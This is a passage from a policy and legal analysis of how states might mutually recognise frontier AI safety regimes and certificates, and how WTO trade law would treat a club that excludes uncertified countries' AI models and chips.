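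A contract between a European customer and a foreign developer would be a poor substitute for AI regulation. It could provide for audits, incident reports and a right to switch the model off, but most victims of a catastrophe would not be parties to it, and no developer could pay for damage on that scale. A foreign government could also override the contract. For that reason, the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that companies could keep using standard clauses for data transfers only if they checked that the recipient could honour them under its own country's law.

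Under a better fallback, the developer would file a safety case directly with a regulator in a member state. The AI Act already works much like this, since foreign providers must meet its duties themselves and appoint a representative in the EU. Club members could also require the developer to accept inspections in its home country and keep the model's weights in an approved country.

The more the fallback costs developers, the more pressure the club puts on foreign governments. Suppose a country has four developers, and each would spend €10 million a year on a second safety case for the club. Approval would save them €40 million a year. A government that expects a safety law to cost its industry more than that will probably do without approval. If there were no fallback and each developer earned €200 million a year in the club's market, approval would be worth €800 million a year, but a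 careful developer would lose that market if its government failed to act. The fallback also lets a developer file a thorough safety case for the model it sells to club members and sell a riskier one everywhere else.

### What an AI adequacy clause would contain

| Element | Article 45 of the GDPR | Possible AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Data flows without further authorisation | Members admit a model without a second safety case, and supply chips and compute without a separate licence |
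| Test | Essentially equivalent protection, effective in practice | Rules and enforcement that leave about as little catastrophic risk as the members' own |
| Evidence | Laws, access by public authorities, independent regulator, treaties | The same, plus the regulator's results on models with planted faults and the government's powers to exempt developers |
| Scope | A country, territory, sector or international organisation | A country, a state such as California, or only developers that accept extra duties |
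| Decision | Opinion from regulators, approval by member states | Published scores from a neutral assessor, then a vote of members |
| Review | At least every four years | Expiry after one or two years, with an immediate review if the regulator loses powers |
| Withdrawal | Not retroactive | New releases stop at once; models already on sale get a fixed period unless assessors find them dangerous |
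| Fallback | Contract clauses, company rules, certification | A safety case filed directly with a member's regulator |

The clause would also have to define a model's country of origin. Since the place of training is a poor guide, members could recognise the specific version that an approved regulator had examined. A later version with weaker safeguards would then need a new examination, no matter where the developer made the change.

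Withdrawing recognition needs more care than it does in privacy law. After the first *Schrems* judgment, companies had a four-month grace period to find other legal grounds for their transfers. Hospitals and banks would need at least as long to replace a model they relied on, but four months would be far too long for a model that had helped someone design a pathogen. Models that assessors find dangerous therefore fall under a separate rule.

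The clause could reduce the favouritism in the EU's system by letting any state apply for assessment and requiring an answer within, say, a year, so that members could not keep putting off an unwelcome applicant.

The AI laws of the EU, California, New York and China do not appear to contain a clause of this kind. California can accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, which is a similar test, but it covers only one duty and applies only within the United States. Among the proposals, the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues comes closest, but it has no fallback for a careful developer in an uncertified state. The EU's AI Act lets foreign testing bodies assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this recognises the testing bodies' work without judging the country's own rules.

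## Mutual recognition of tests and audits

Under mutual recognition, states keep their own rules but accept each other's tests, audits or certificates. This differs from harmonisation, in which states adopt the same rules. Mutual recognition is also reciprocal and narrower than an adequacy decision, in which one side judges another country's whole system.

Suppose Canada and Britain both make developers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and Canada also requires a test for cyberattacks. The two governments would harmonise their rules by agreeing on a single list of tests. Canadian officials would make an adequacy decision by judging whether Britain's shorter list protected people about as well as their own. Under mutual recognition, the Canadian regulator would accept a British laboratory's report on biological weapons, so a developer with that report would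 need only the cyberattack test to enter the Canadian market.

### Conformity assessment and Article 39

Conformity assessment means checking a product against the rules that apply to it. The maker may do this itself or may need an outside body to test, inspect or certify the product. In EU law, the authorised outside bodies are called notified bodies.

The EU has agreements with Australia, Japan, the United States and others under which laboratories on one side can check certain goods against the other side's rules. A Japanese manufacturer can have radio equipment tested in Japan for sale in Europe, even where Japanese and European rules differ.

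*Article 39* of the AI Act similarly allows a testing body in a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of a notified body. The testing body must meet the requirements for European bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under *Recital 127* in the Act's preamble, the European Commission should pursue such agreements.

Article 39 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 but does little for frontier models, because it belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. The EU has postponed the duties on those systems, and many of their providers may assess themselves, which leaves no outside certificate to recognise. A Canadian laboratory might one day certify recruitment software for Europe, but Article 39 gives it no role in approving a frontier model.

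Third-party certificates are scarce elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions and found that 90 relied on self-assessment, while 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Accreditation bodies in many countries already recognise one another's work through two international networks, IAF and ILAC, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* counts membership as a sign that a country can handle certificates from abroad. But accreditation shows that a laboratory applies a standard properly, and frontier AI has few settled standards.

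### One audit for five medical regulators

A company that sells heart monitors in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States could face an inspection from each country's regulator. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which those regulators piloted from 2014 to 2016, one audit can serve all five. The audit covers the company's quality management system, meaning the procedures it uses to design, make and correct its products.

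Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), the manufacturer chooses and pays an auditing organisation. The auditors check the manufacturer against an international standard and the requirements of each country where it sells. Each regulator then reads the report and makes its own decision, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). The FDA, the American regulator, may accept the report instead of a routine inspection. Australia's regulator uses it as part of the evidence for market approval, according to *MDSAP*, a leaflet from BSI, one of the auditing organisations.

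An auditor that depends on its client's fee has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the regulators assess the auditors every year in a four-year cycle and send officials to observe some audits. They also recognise auditing organisations jointly, so an auditor cannot enter the scheme through one friendly regulator. A manufacturer can still choose the recognised auditor it expects to be most lenient.

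The scheme was easier to join because it added no new requirements for manufacturers. Even so, the EU and Britain are only observers. They attend meetings but do not use the reports in place of their own checks.

For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a single audit of a developer's security, incident reporting and internal controls. Scholefield and colleagues note that methods for such audits are better established than methods for testing models, because other high-risk industries already use them, and that auditors may need less sensitive information. States could start recognising these audits before they agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. A developer could pass the audit and still release an unsafe model, just as a well-run factory can make a badly designed device.

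### Aircraft certification after the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators go further and rely on each other's judgement of the product itself. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept each other's findings on aircraft designs. The manufacturer's home authority certifies a new design, and the other authority then validates it, relying as far as practical on the home authority's tests.

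As amended, the FAA's *Annex 1 of the U.S.-EU Safety Agreement* limits the validating authority to eight working hours on the simplest designs and, on more complex ones, to a quarter of the steps in a full certification. The limits follow a plan that the two authorities signed in 2016 to reduce duplicate work.

Boeing's 737 MAX showed the weakness of relying on another regulator. Boeing had added software, MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to the agency as new or critical when EASA validated the design. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

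EASA banned the aircraft on 12 March 2019. Its conditions for lifting the ban included certifying Boeing's changes itself and reviewing systems that the agreement had left to the FAA, as AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) reported. The work took 20 people almost 20 months, according to Airport Technology. They looked beyond MCAS and found that a fault in one bundle of wires could also push the nose down, which the original certification should have ruled out.

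EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agreement had steadily reduced his agency's part in American projects. "We have stopped this trend", he said, according to AIN (2021). He warned that closer scrutiny would delay approvals. But EASA kept recognition, since Ky accepted that his staff could not check every analysis manufacturers produce. He wanted them to examine whatever was critical to safety. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the two systems were still largely similar and that each used streamlined checks on the other's approvals.

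EASA could take back the work because it had kept engineers who knew how to certify an airliner. An AI regulator that had accepted foreign certificates for ten years might have nobody left who could run the tests. The MAX case also suggests that a second regulator needs its own way to find out what has changed. A developer could describe a model as a minor update when further training had made it much better at finding software flaws, and a regulator that checked only the declared changes would miss the improvement.

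### Joint testing of frontier models

Since 2024, government testing bodies for AI, many of them called AI safety institutes, have cooperated through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They held three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) describes the second, which tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages.

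The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that the institutes mainly wanted to study their own methods. In one part, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two models the same hacking tasks and then varied the settings. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Both models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their abilities.

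In the other part, which Singapore led, testers checked in nine languages whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. They used two AI models as judges, whose verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient. Two honest institutes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if only one of them used an AI judge. Before recognising each other's results, states would have to agree on the settings, the judges and how to treat failed runs.

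The network has begun this work. By February 2026 its members had agreed that evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, but they had not settled how flexible a standard report should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July they completed their first guidance on best practice, which covers how to make results comparable (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

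No published agreement appears to commit one institute to accepting another's results. Britain's 2024 memorandum with the United States provides for a shared approach to evaluation and at least one joint test, and its agreement with Australia covers best practice and research findings. The closest step to this is the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October. The two governments will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, but are only exploring coordinated evaluations.

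In November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The US government did not sign. The signatories agreed to build a common evaluation framework and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers could then have to meet safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which leaves room for recognising foreign standards.

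Two proposals go further. *Looking ahead* (2025), from Oxford, suggests that Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office align how they measure risk so that each can recognise the other's measurements. *G7 France*, which Chan and two colleagues wrote for the 2026 summit, proposes that G7 governments accept each other's pre-deployment assessments of high-risk AI agents, including those that support military decisions. Military systems seem a poor place to start, because governments would be least willing to share the evidence on them.

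An institute also needs access to a model before it can report on it. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release, but reversed this in October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Other governments would find it hard to recognise American results in return. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the metrics when it completed its voluntary testing framework in August.

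### The testing standards Altman asked for

At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing" (Newsday, 2026). Common test methods would make recognition much easier, because regulators could tell from a foreign report how the tests were run. Governments could still set different limits on what they allow.

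Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the G7 should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help set the standards and the standards are enforceable. It says enforcement is needed because a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion", and cites the FATF's blacklist and the Basel rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce. Including governments and civil society has become more pressing because OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on their own standards body.

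Brookings is right that a test changes little if a developer can fail it and release the model anyway, but enforcement cannot make a poor test reliable. Brookings would also use the standards to promote competition, for example by giving other companies access to computing power. Including competition measures would make agreement harder, and governments could enforce a narrow safety standard without them.

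### When developers choose the most lenient certifier

If every member of a club accepts every other member's certificate, developers have a reason to apply wherever approval is easiest. A lenient regulator also gains, because applicants bring fees and perhaps investment. If that regulator carelessly approves a dangerous model, the developer can sell it in every member's market.

Suppose a club has ten members. Nine regulators each catch nine in ten dangerous models, and the tenth catches three in ten. Developers in each country produce ten dangerous models, making 100 in all. If each developer must apply at home, the nine stricter regulators miss one model each and the lenient one misses seven, so 16 get through. If developers can choose where to apply, they all go to the lenient regulator and 70 models get through.

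Letting developers choose their regulator is dangerous even if no regulator is lenient. If each of ten regulators catches nine in ten dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, a developer that submits a dangerous model to each in turn has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one approval. Members would need a shared register of refusals so that a rejected developer could not simply apply to another regulator.

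The table compares remedies using the ten-member example. For simplicity, it assumes that a second check is independent of the first.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models admitted, out of 100 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers choose any regulator | 70 | The most lenient regulator sets the standard for all |
| Free choice, with minimum standards and peer review that raise the lenient regulator to six in ten | 40 | Slow, and a regulator can comply on paper |
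| Free choice, but a strict member rechecks a random quarter of approvals and can refuse them | About 54 | Most approvals go unchecked |
| Shared assessors who catch nine in ten, assigned by lot | 10 | Every member shares the same blind spots |
| Developers must apply at home | 16 | A regulator may favour its own companies |
| Developers apply at home, and a strict member rechecks every approval | About 2 | Two full reviews for each model |

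Minimum standards can require a regulator to run certain tests and employ enough qualified staff, but they do not show whether the staff look hard for problems. The standards therefore need to be paired with peer review, in which officials from other members examine the regulator's work. Reviewers may go easy on a colleague who will later review them. Watching audits as they happen, as medical regulators do, would help, since a regulator can tidy its files before a visit more easily than it can fake a competent test.

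The right to refuse recognition lets a member protect itself without waiting for the others to agree. A member can also use it to keep out a rival's products, and if members refuse often, recognition saves developers little. The members could require published safety reasons for each refusal and limit routine rechecks to the most dangerous abilities.

Sharing assessors would make good use of scarce expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier models. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, and the American one has far fewer resources. Most members of a large club could not build a competent laboratory soon, so they would depend on a few institutes anyway.

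An auditor that wants the company it assesses to renew its contract has much the same reason to be lenient as a regulator that wants more applicants. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed in December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. A club could instead assign auditors by lot and pay them from a common fund.

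The aviation agreement has a simpler way to limit companies' choice of regulator. The FAA accepts applications only from companies in the United States, and EASA only from companies in the EU. An AI developer could get around such a rule by opening a foreign subsidiary, so the club would have to define a developer's home as the place where its staff train the model and control the weights. Each regulator would also be judging companies that its own government may want to succeed, so another member would need to do a second check.

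In the earlier example, ten models on sale in thirty countries would need 300 separate national reviews. A home review and one full recheck of each model would reduce this to 20. Members could reduce the work further by rechecking only the tests for catastrophic misuse, but the recheck would then miss other faults. The second regulator would have to run those tests itself, on the model the developer intends to release, because if it only read the first regulator's file, it could repeat the first regulator's mistakes.

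## What world trade law allows

Club members make trade easier by accepting each other's certificates, but a club also has to keep some products out. Most of the states it might exclude belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members have promised to limit barriers to one another's exports and to treat all members alike.

Suppose the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan form a club that bars AI products and services from any state whose safety regime it has not found comparable. It accepts South Korea's regime and rejects India's, so an Indian developer can no longer sell its chatbot in the club's markets. If India complains to the WTO, a panel of trade experts will hear the case. India has to show that the ban breaks a WTO rule, and the club's members then have to justify the ban under one of the exceptions.

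### Whether AI is a good or a service

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) adds requirements that compulsory technical rules on goods must meet. Sekine concludes in *EU’s AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that AI can be either a good or a service. A receptionist robot is a good, while a chatbot that answers from a server abroad is a service. A navigation program is harder to classify, because a driver can buy it inside a device or download it as an app. The EU favours the services rules in such cases, although its AI Act treats AI systems mainly as products.

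| What the club blocks | Agreement | What India could claim |
|---|---|---|
| A robot with AI inside | GATT, and TBT if the club sets technical rules for the robot | A ban on imports; worse treatment than South Korean robots get |
| A chatbot on a server in India | GATS | Worse treatment than South Korean chatbots get; closure of a market that members had promised to open |
| A program sold both in a device and as an app | Disputed | Either of the above |
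| Advanced chips ordered by an Indian company | GATT | A ban on exports; worse treatment than South Korean buyers get |

The classification matters because governments opened trade in goods much further than trade in services. Under GATS, each member listed the services it was willing to open and promised market access and equal treatment with domestic suppliers only for those services. But the duty to treat all foreign countries alike covers nearly every service, listed or not.

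Most of these lists date from the 1990s, so they don't mention chatbots. Trager and colleagues concede that lawyers dispute whether trade law covers AI, but assume that it does because the WTO's Appellate Body has applied old promises to new technology. In 2009 it held that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings included music sold over the internet. India could similarly argue that a chatbot falls under the computer services that the EU and others opened decades ago.

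Trager and colleagues also defend their import ban as a legitimate technical barrier under TBT, which lets governments set product rules for safety or national security. This defence works for a rule requiring every robot to pass a certain test, but less well for a ban that depends on the laws of the developer's country. In 2014 the Appellate Body considered an EU ban on seal products that exempted those from traditional Inuit hunts. It found that the ban did not lay down product characteristics, because it depended on who had hunted the seal and why. TBT can also cover production methods related to a product's characteristics, but the judges did not decide whether the seal rules qualified. TBT does not cover services, so the club could not use it to defend its ban on the Indian chatbot.

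### Where the ban breaks the rules

*The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg, 2026) sets out the main obligations for goods. A WTO member must treat all its trading partners equally and must not discriminate between imported and domestic goods. It may not charge duties above the ceilings it has agreed to, and it generally may not ban imports.

The club's ban would probably break several of these rules. It is an outright prohibition, and it refuses Indian robots while admitting similar South Korean ones. If a careful European developer can get its model approved but an equally careful Indian developer cannot apply, the club also treats foreign suppliers worse than its own.

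For services, the closest precedent is *US–Gambling*, in which Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws kept its online casinos out of the United States. The Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the United States had promised, apparently without meaning to, to open its market to such services, and that a complete ban amounted to a prohibited quota of zero. Sekine thinks the EU's AI Act could break the same GATS rule if it kept out services that the EU had promised to admit. A ban on every supplier from India would be a clearer breach, because no Indian supplier could avoid it by improving its model.

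The club might reply that a tested model and an untested one are not similar products, so it may treat them differently. A 2001 case over France's ban on asbestos gives this argument some support, because the Appellate Body held that a product's danger to health counts in deciding whether it is similar to another. But the argument fails for the careful Indian developer, whose model may be as safe as any South Korean one and is refused because of where it comes from.

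### Rules about how a product was made

The argument about similar products is harder when a rule concerns how a product is made rather than the product itself. In 1991 and 1994, panels ruled against American bans on tuna from countries whose fishing methods killed too many dolphins. The 1991 panel reasoned that the harm to dolphins did not affect tuna as a product. GATT's members never adopted either ruling, and later decisions have been more permissive. Lawyers still disagree about whether such a rule breaches GATT and therefore needs a justification.

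Some AI safety rules affect the product itself, while others concern only how it is made. Safety training changes how a model behaves, so the customer gets a different product. Filing a safety case does not change the model, though it may lead the developer to fix something. Trager and colleagues suggest in one place a broad ban on anything that an uncertified model helped to make, which would regulate only production. In the earlier accounting program example, the ban would apply to one of two identical copies of the code because an uncertified model had written part of it.

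Trager and colleagues say the exceptions "arguably" cover production methods as well as final products. That seems right, but it means the club would probably have to win under the exceptions, where it bears the burden of proof.

### The necessity test

Article XX of GATT and Article XIV of GATS let a member break the ordinary rules when necessary to protect human life or health, public morals, and a few other interests. Sekine thinks the aims of the EU's AI Act could fit these exceptions, even the protection of fundamental rights, which might count as public morals. Preventing a model from helping someone make a biological weapon would fit more easily.

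Neither list includes protecting domestic companies from cheaper foreign rivals. A club can therefore defend its ban as a safety measure, but not as a way to equalise developers' costs. It should also judge foreign regimes on safety rather than compliance costs. If officials rejected India because its developers spent €15 million less on compliance, that reasoning would help India win a trade dispute.

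The Appellate Body developed its test of necessity in *Korea–Beef* (2000). South Korea made small shops choose between selling imported and domestic beef, to stop them from passing off cheap foreign meat as Korean. The judges accepted the aim of preventing fraud, but noted that South Korea dealt with similar frauds through inspections, record-keeping and fines. It could have done the same for beef. The Appellate Body later applied this approach to services in *US–Gambling*.

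Trager and colleagues list the four factors that judges weigh:

1. how important the interest is that the measure protects
2. how much the measure contributes to protecting it
3. how much the measure restricts trade
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

They expect a ban on uncertified AI to satisfy the first factor easily because it protects lives, and they think this would also help to excuse a severe restriction. They say the second and fourth factors depend on the design, but conclude that the controls would probably pass if they were effective and followed internationally agreed standards.

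The first step is sound. Judges have given governments latitude when lives are at stake, and in the asbestos case they let a government rely on respected scientific opinion even if most experts disagreed. So the club would not have to wait for a consensus that frontier models could cause a catastrophe.

The ban's contribution to safety is more doubtful, because it would protect European patients from an unsafe Indian chatbot much better than it would stop criminals from using one. The members could argue that the ban also pushes India to regulate, which would make everyone safer. Judges have accepted this kind of reasoning about future effects. In a 2007 ruling on Brazil's import ban on retreaded tyres, which wear out sooner and add to dangerous waste, the Appellate Body did not require Brazil to measure how much waste the ban had prevented. But the club would have to explain why the ban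 was likely to make India regulate.

The fourth factor is the hardest for a ban on whole countries. Suppose India has five frontier developers, four of them careful. A national ban keeps out all five models to stop one. If the club's regulators instead examined each model and caught nine in ten dangerous ones, they would admit the four careful developers and nearly always stop the fifth. A panel would ask why the club had not done this.

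The club's best defence of a ban is that its regulators cannot watch training in India, inspect the developers there or notice every later change to a model. An alternative counts only if it provides the protection the member has chosen, and reviewing a finished foreign model may not. This defence is much weaker against a developer that agrees to inspections in its own country and keeps its model's weights in an approved one. Trager and colleagues' conclusion therefore skips a step, because a ban can be effective but unnecessary if a narrower one would work as well.

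A club that charged a flat tariff on all goods from outsiders, as Nordhaus proposed for climate policy, would have an even weaker case. The tariff would break both the ceilings on duties and the rule of equal treatment, and a duty on Indian shirts, for example, has no direct connection with the danger of Indian AI models.

### Demanding the same programme

A measure that passes the necessity test can still fail, because the opening clause of each list of exceptions forbids members to apply a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably or is a disguised restriction on trade. The United States lost *US–Gambling* on this point. The judges accepted that its laws were necessary to protect public morals and order, but the United States had not shown that those laws also stopped American companies from taking remote bets on horse races.

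*US–Shrimp* is the closest case to a club that certifies countries. An American law barred shrimp imports from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. In practice, a country could qualify only by requiring its boats to use turtle excluder devices, as American boats did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

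In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict shrimp imports to protect turtles, but objected to how it had applied the restrictions. American officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, without considering whether it suited their conditions. They refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used the approved device. They had negotiated seriously with some countries in the Americas but not with the four complainants, and had given some countries three years to adapt and others four months. Countries applying for certification got no hearing, no written reasons and no way to appeal.

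The United States kept the law but applied it differently. A country could now qualify with a different programme if it was comparably effective, and American officials offered to negotiate with the complainants. Malaysia challenged this and lost in 2001. The judges held that the new version was flexible enough, and that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement.

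For an AI club, the case supports making access conditional on a foreign government's rules, which is the central idea of jurisdictional certification. But the club could not admit only countries that have copied its law. For example, it could not refuse a state that put inspectors inside its large companies merely because that state did not require safety cases. The 1998 judgment also makes it risky to exclude a careful developer because its state is uncertified. That developer is in the same position as a shrimp boat that used the right net but came from an uncertified country.

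Admitting allies for political reasons would be just as risky. Brazil lost the tyre case because it exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur for reasons unrelated to reducing waste. If the club admitted an ally with a weak AI regulator but rejected India for the same weakness, India could cite that ruling.

### The security exception

Governments might hope to avoid these tests by calling AI a matter of national security. Under Article XXI of GATT, nothing in the agreement prevents a member from taking action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Trager and colleagues rely on this exception as a fallback. But the action must also relate to nuclear materials or to arms and supplies for a military establishment, be taken in "time of war or other emergency in international relations", or carry out obligations under the United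 Nations Charter (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*).

Governments avoided asking panels to interpret the security exception for about seventy years. The first case involved Russia, which had restricted Ukrainian road and rail traffic across its territory to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia argued that each member decides for itself what its security requires, so the panel had no power to judge, and it did not try to rebut Ukraine's specific claims. Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) explains that the panel rejected this argument but still found for Russia, because relations with Ukraine had been in a state of emergency since 2014. Under the ruling, a panel decides whether an emergency exists, and the member then has wide freedom to decide what it needs to do in response.

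That panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough. In December 2022, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, other panels applied similar reasoning to the 25 per cent steel and 10 per cent aluminium tariffs that the United States had imposed in 2018. The United States argued that a worldwide glut of metal threatened its security, but the panels found that the glut was not an emergency in international relations. The American government rejected the rulings and said that the WTO should not decide such matters.

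That month, another panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. Sekine notes that the panel also said an emergency need not be military. If a foreign AI model had helped to cause a disaster and its home government refused to act, the resulting breakdown in relations might therefore qualify as an emergency. A permanent safety rule adopted in peacetime almost certainly could not be justified this way, and Sekine reaches the same conclusion about the EU's AI Act.

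In theory, a club could rely on United Nations obligations. A 2004 Security Council resolution requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and a club might argue that this covers AI models that could help build such weapons. The argument would be novel, and either the United States or China could veto a new resolution on AI.

### China's complaint about chips

GATT restricts export bans as well as import bans, so withholding chips raises the same questions. In December 2022 China requested consultations, the compulsory first stage of a dispute, over the American controls on advanced chips. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, records that China has since amended its complaint three times without taking it to a panel. China argues that the controls are export bans that discriminate against it, and that the United States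 uses them to keep its technological lead. By China's count, the American control list covers about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements. Taiwan, citing its 26 per cent share of world chip revenue, asked to join the consultations. USTR, the American trade office, replied that national security issues lie outside WTO review.

Few governments have challenged export controls under world trade law. Czechoslovakia complained about American controls in 1949, and the other members rejected its claim. South Korea complained about Japanese controls in 2019 and later dropped the case. Most lawyers have long assumed that such controls are lawful, but Jaffe concludes that the legality of the American chip controls is "a surprisingly close call".

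The category for military supplies may cover chips that could reach the Chinese armed forces, but it would be much harder to apply to a Brazilian start-up that lost its supply because Brazil had no frontier AI law. A club that withheld chips on safety grounds would therefore need the health exception, and would have to show why it could not sell Brazil chips under supervision instead. Any country could qualify for chips by improving its rules, which would give the club one advantage over the present American controls, because the judges in *US–Shrimp* cared a great deal about whether outsiders had a fair chance to comply.

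### Russia's case against the carbon levy

A current dispute may clarify how much freedom governments have to charge or block imports because of how producers made them. Russia asked for consultations over the EU's carbon border levy in May 2025. S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025) described this as the first formal WTO challenge to the levy. The EU declined to talk and opposed Russia's request for a panel in July 2026. A second request succeeds automatically, according to dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026), and the WTO set up the panel on 25 September.

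Russia calls the EU's carbon border levy protectionism in the guise of climate policy. Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns* lists Russia's targets, including the default emission values, the method of calculating emissions and the verification rules. An AI club's equivalents would be the score it gives a country that supplies no evidence, the tests it runs and the auditors it accepts. Russia also says the free allowances that the EU gives its own industry are an illegal export subsidy, because officials consider a sector's exports when deciding who qualifies. A club that paid for its own developers' safety tests would be wise not to link the money to foreign sales.

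The EU says that its carbon border levy is even-handed and complies with WTO rules. But Magnaghi argues in *The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals* that several features would breach the equal-treatment rules, including the country exemptions and the credit for carbon prices paid abroad. The levy would then have to satisfy the environmental exceptions and their opening clause. The credit is especially vulnerable after *US–Shrimp* because it ignores foreign climate rules that set no carbon price, though the EU can answer that cleaner production lowers the charge anyway. A flat ban on AI from countries without a safety law would give a careful developer no similar relief.

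Other governments may learn less from this case than they hope. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026), the EU says it has in effect suspended its WTO obligations to Russia to protect its essential security interests. If the panel decided the case on that ground, it might say little about the levy itself. However, *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia's request* (EUROMETAL, 2026) reports that the EU will take part in the proceedings and wants an objective assessment because it expects to win.

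### Clauses that protect source code

Trade agreements outside the WTO may restrict what a club's regulators can demand as evidence. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each party from requiring access to the source code of another party's software, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of sale. The United States has a similar agreement with Japan. The Trans-Pacific trade pact (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada and Britain, protects the source code of mass-market software.

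Governments wrote the source code clauses in trade agreements mainly to stop countries such as China from forcing companies to hand over technology. The clauses could now protect an American developer that refused to show its code to a Canadian AI regulator. The US agreement with Canada and Mexico does let regulators obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, provided they keep it confidential. It is debatable whether this exception covers a routine review of every new model. It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as source code, since a computer produces them in training and no programmer writes them.

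Trade clauses that restrict demands for source code are probably a smaller obstacle than they look. Both the North American agreement and the CPTPP incorporate the GATS exceptions, so a regulator could defend a demand for code as necessary for safety. It could usually avoid the dispute by asking for the model to test and the developer's own test results, since reading code reveals little about what a trained model can do. But an assessor who suspected a hidden trigger in the model might also want the training code.

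Support for the clauses has also weakened. In 2023 the United States stopped backing them in the WTO's e-commerce talks, and they are not among the 13 topics that Sekine lists as settled that December. He also cites a footnote in the EU's revised trade agreement with Japan that confirms either side may require certification of AI products before they go on sale. Member states of a new club could add similar wording to their existing agreements.

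### Winning a case without an appeal court

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to take new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing. The United States did this in February 2026, after a panel report in China's case over American tax credits (WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026)). Although the EU calls every month for a working appeal system, it did the same in September 2025 in a dispute with Indonesia (WTO's *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel* (2025)).

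Some WTO members, including the EU, Canada, Japan and China but not India or the United States, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. China could therefore obtain a final ruling against the EU's part in the club's ban. The EU could block a final ruling in India's favour unless both agreed to arbitration. If the United States joined the club, nobody could obtain a final ruling against it without its consent.

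A club could thus keep an unlawful ban for years. But it could not get a binding ruling against a state such as India that retaliated unlawfully, and since 2021 EU law has let the EU retaliate when an opponent blocks a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. The outcome of disputes would then depend on market size, which helps the EU and hurts smaller members. Breaking the rules would also make it harder to persuade outsiders that the club existed for safety.

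Delay also helps the defendant. Russia waited sixteen months between its first request and the creation of a panel, which has yet to rule. WTO remedies normally apply only to the future, so a developer would not be compensated for two years of lost sales. By then the club might be applying its rules to a new generation of models.

### Designing a club to survive a challenge

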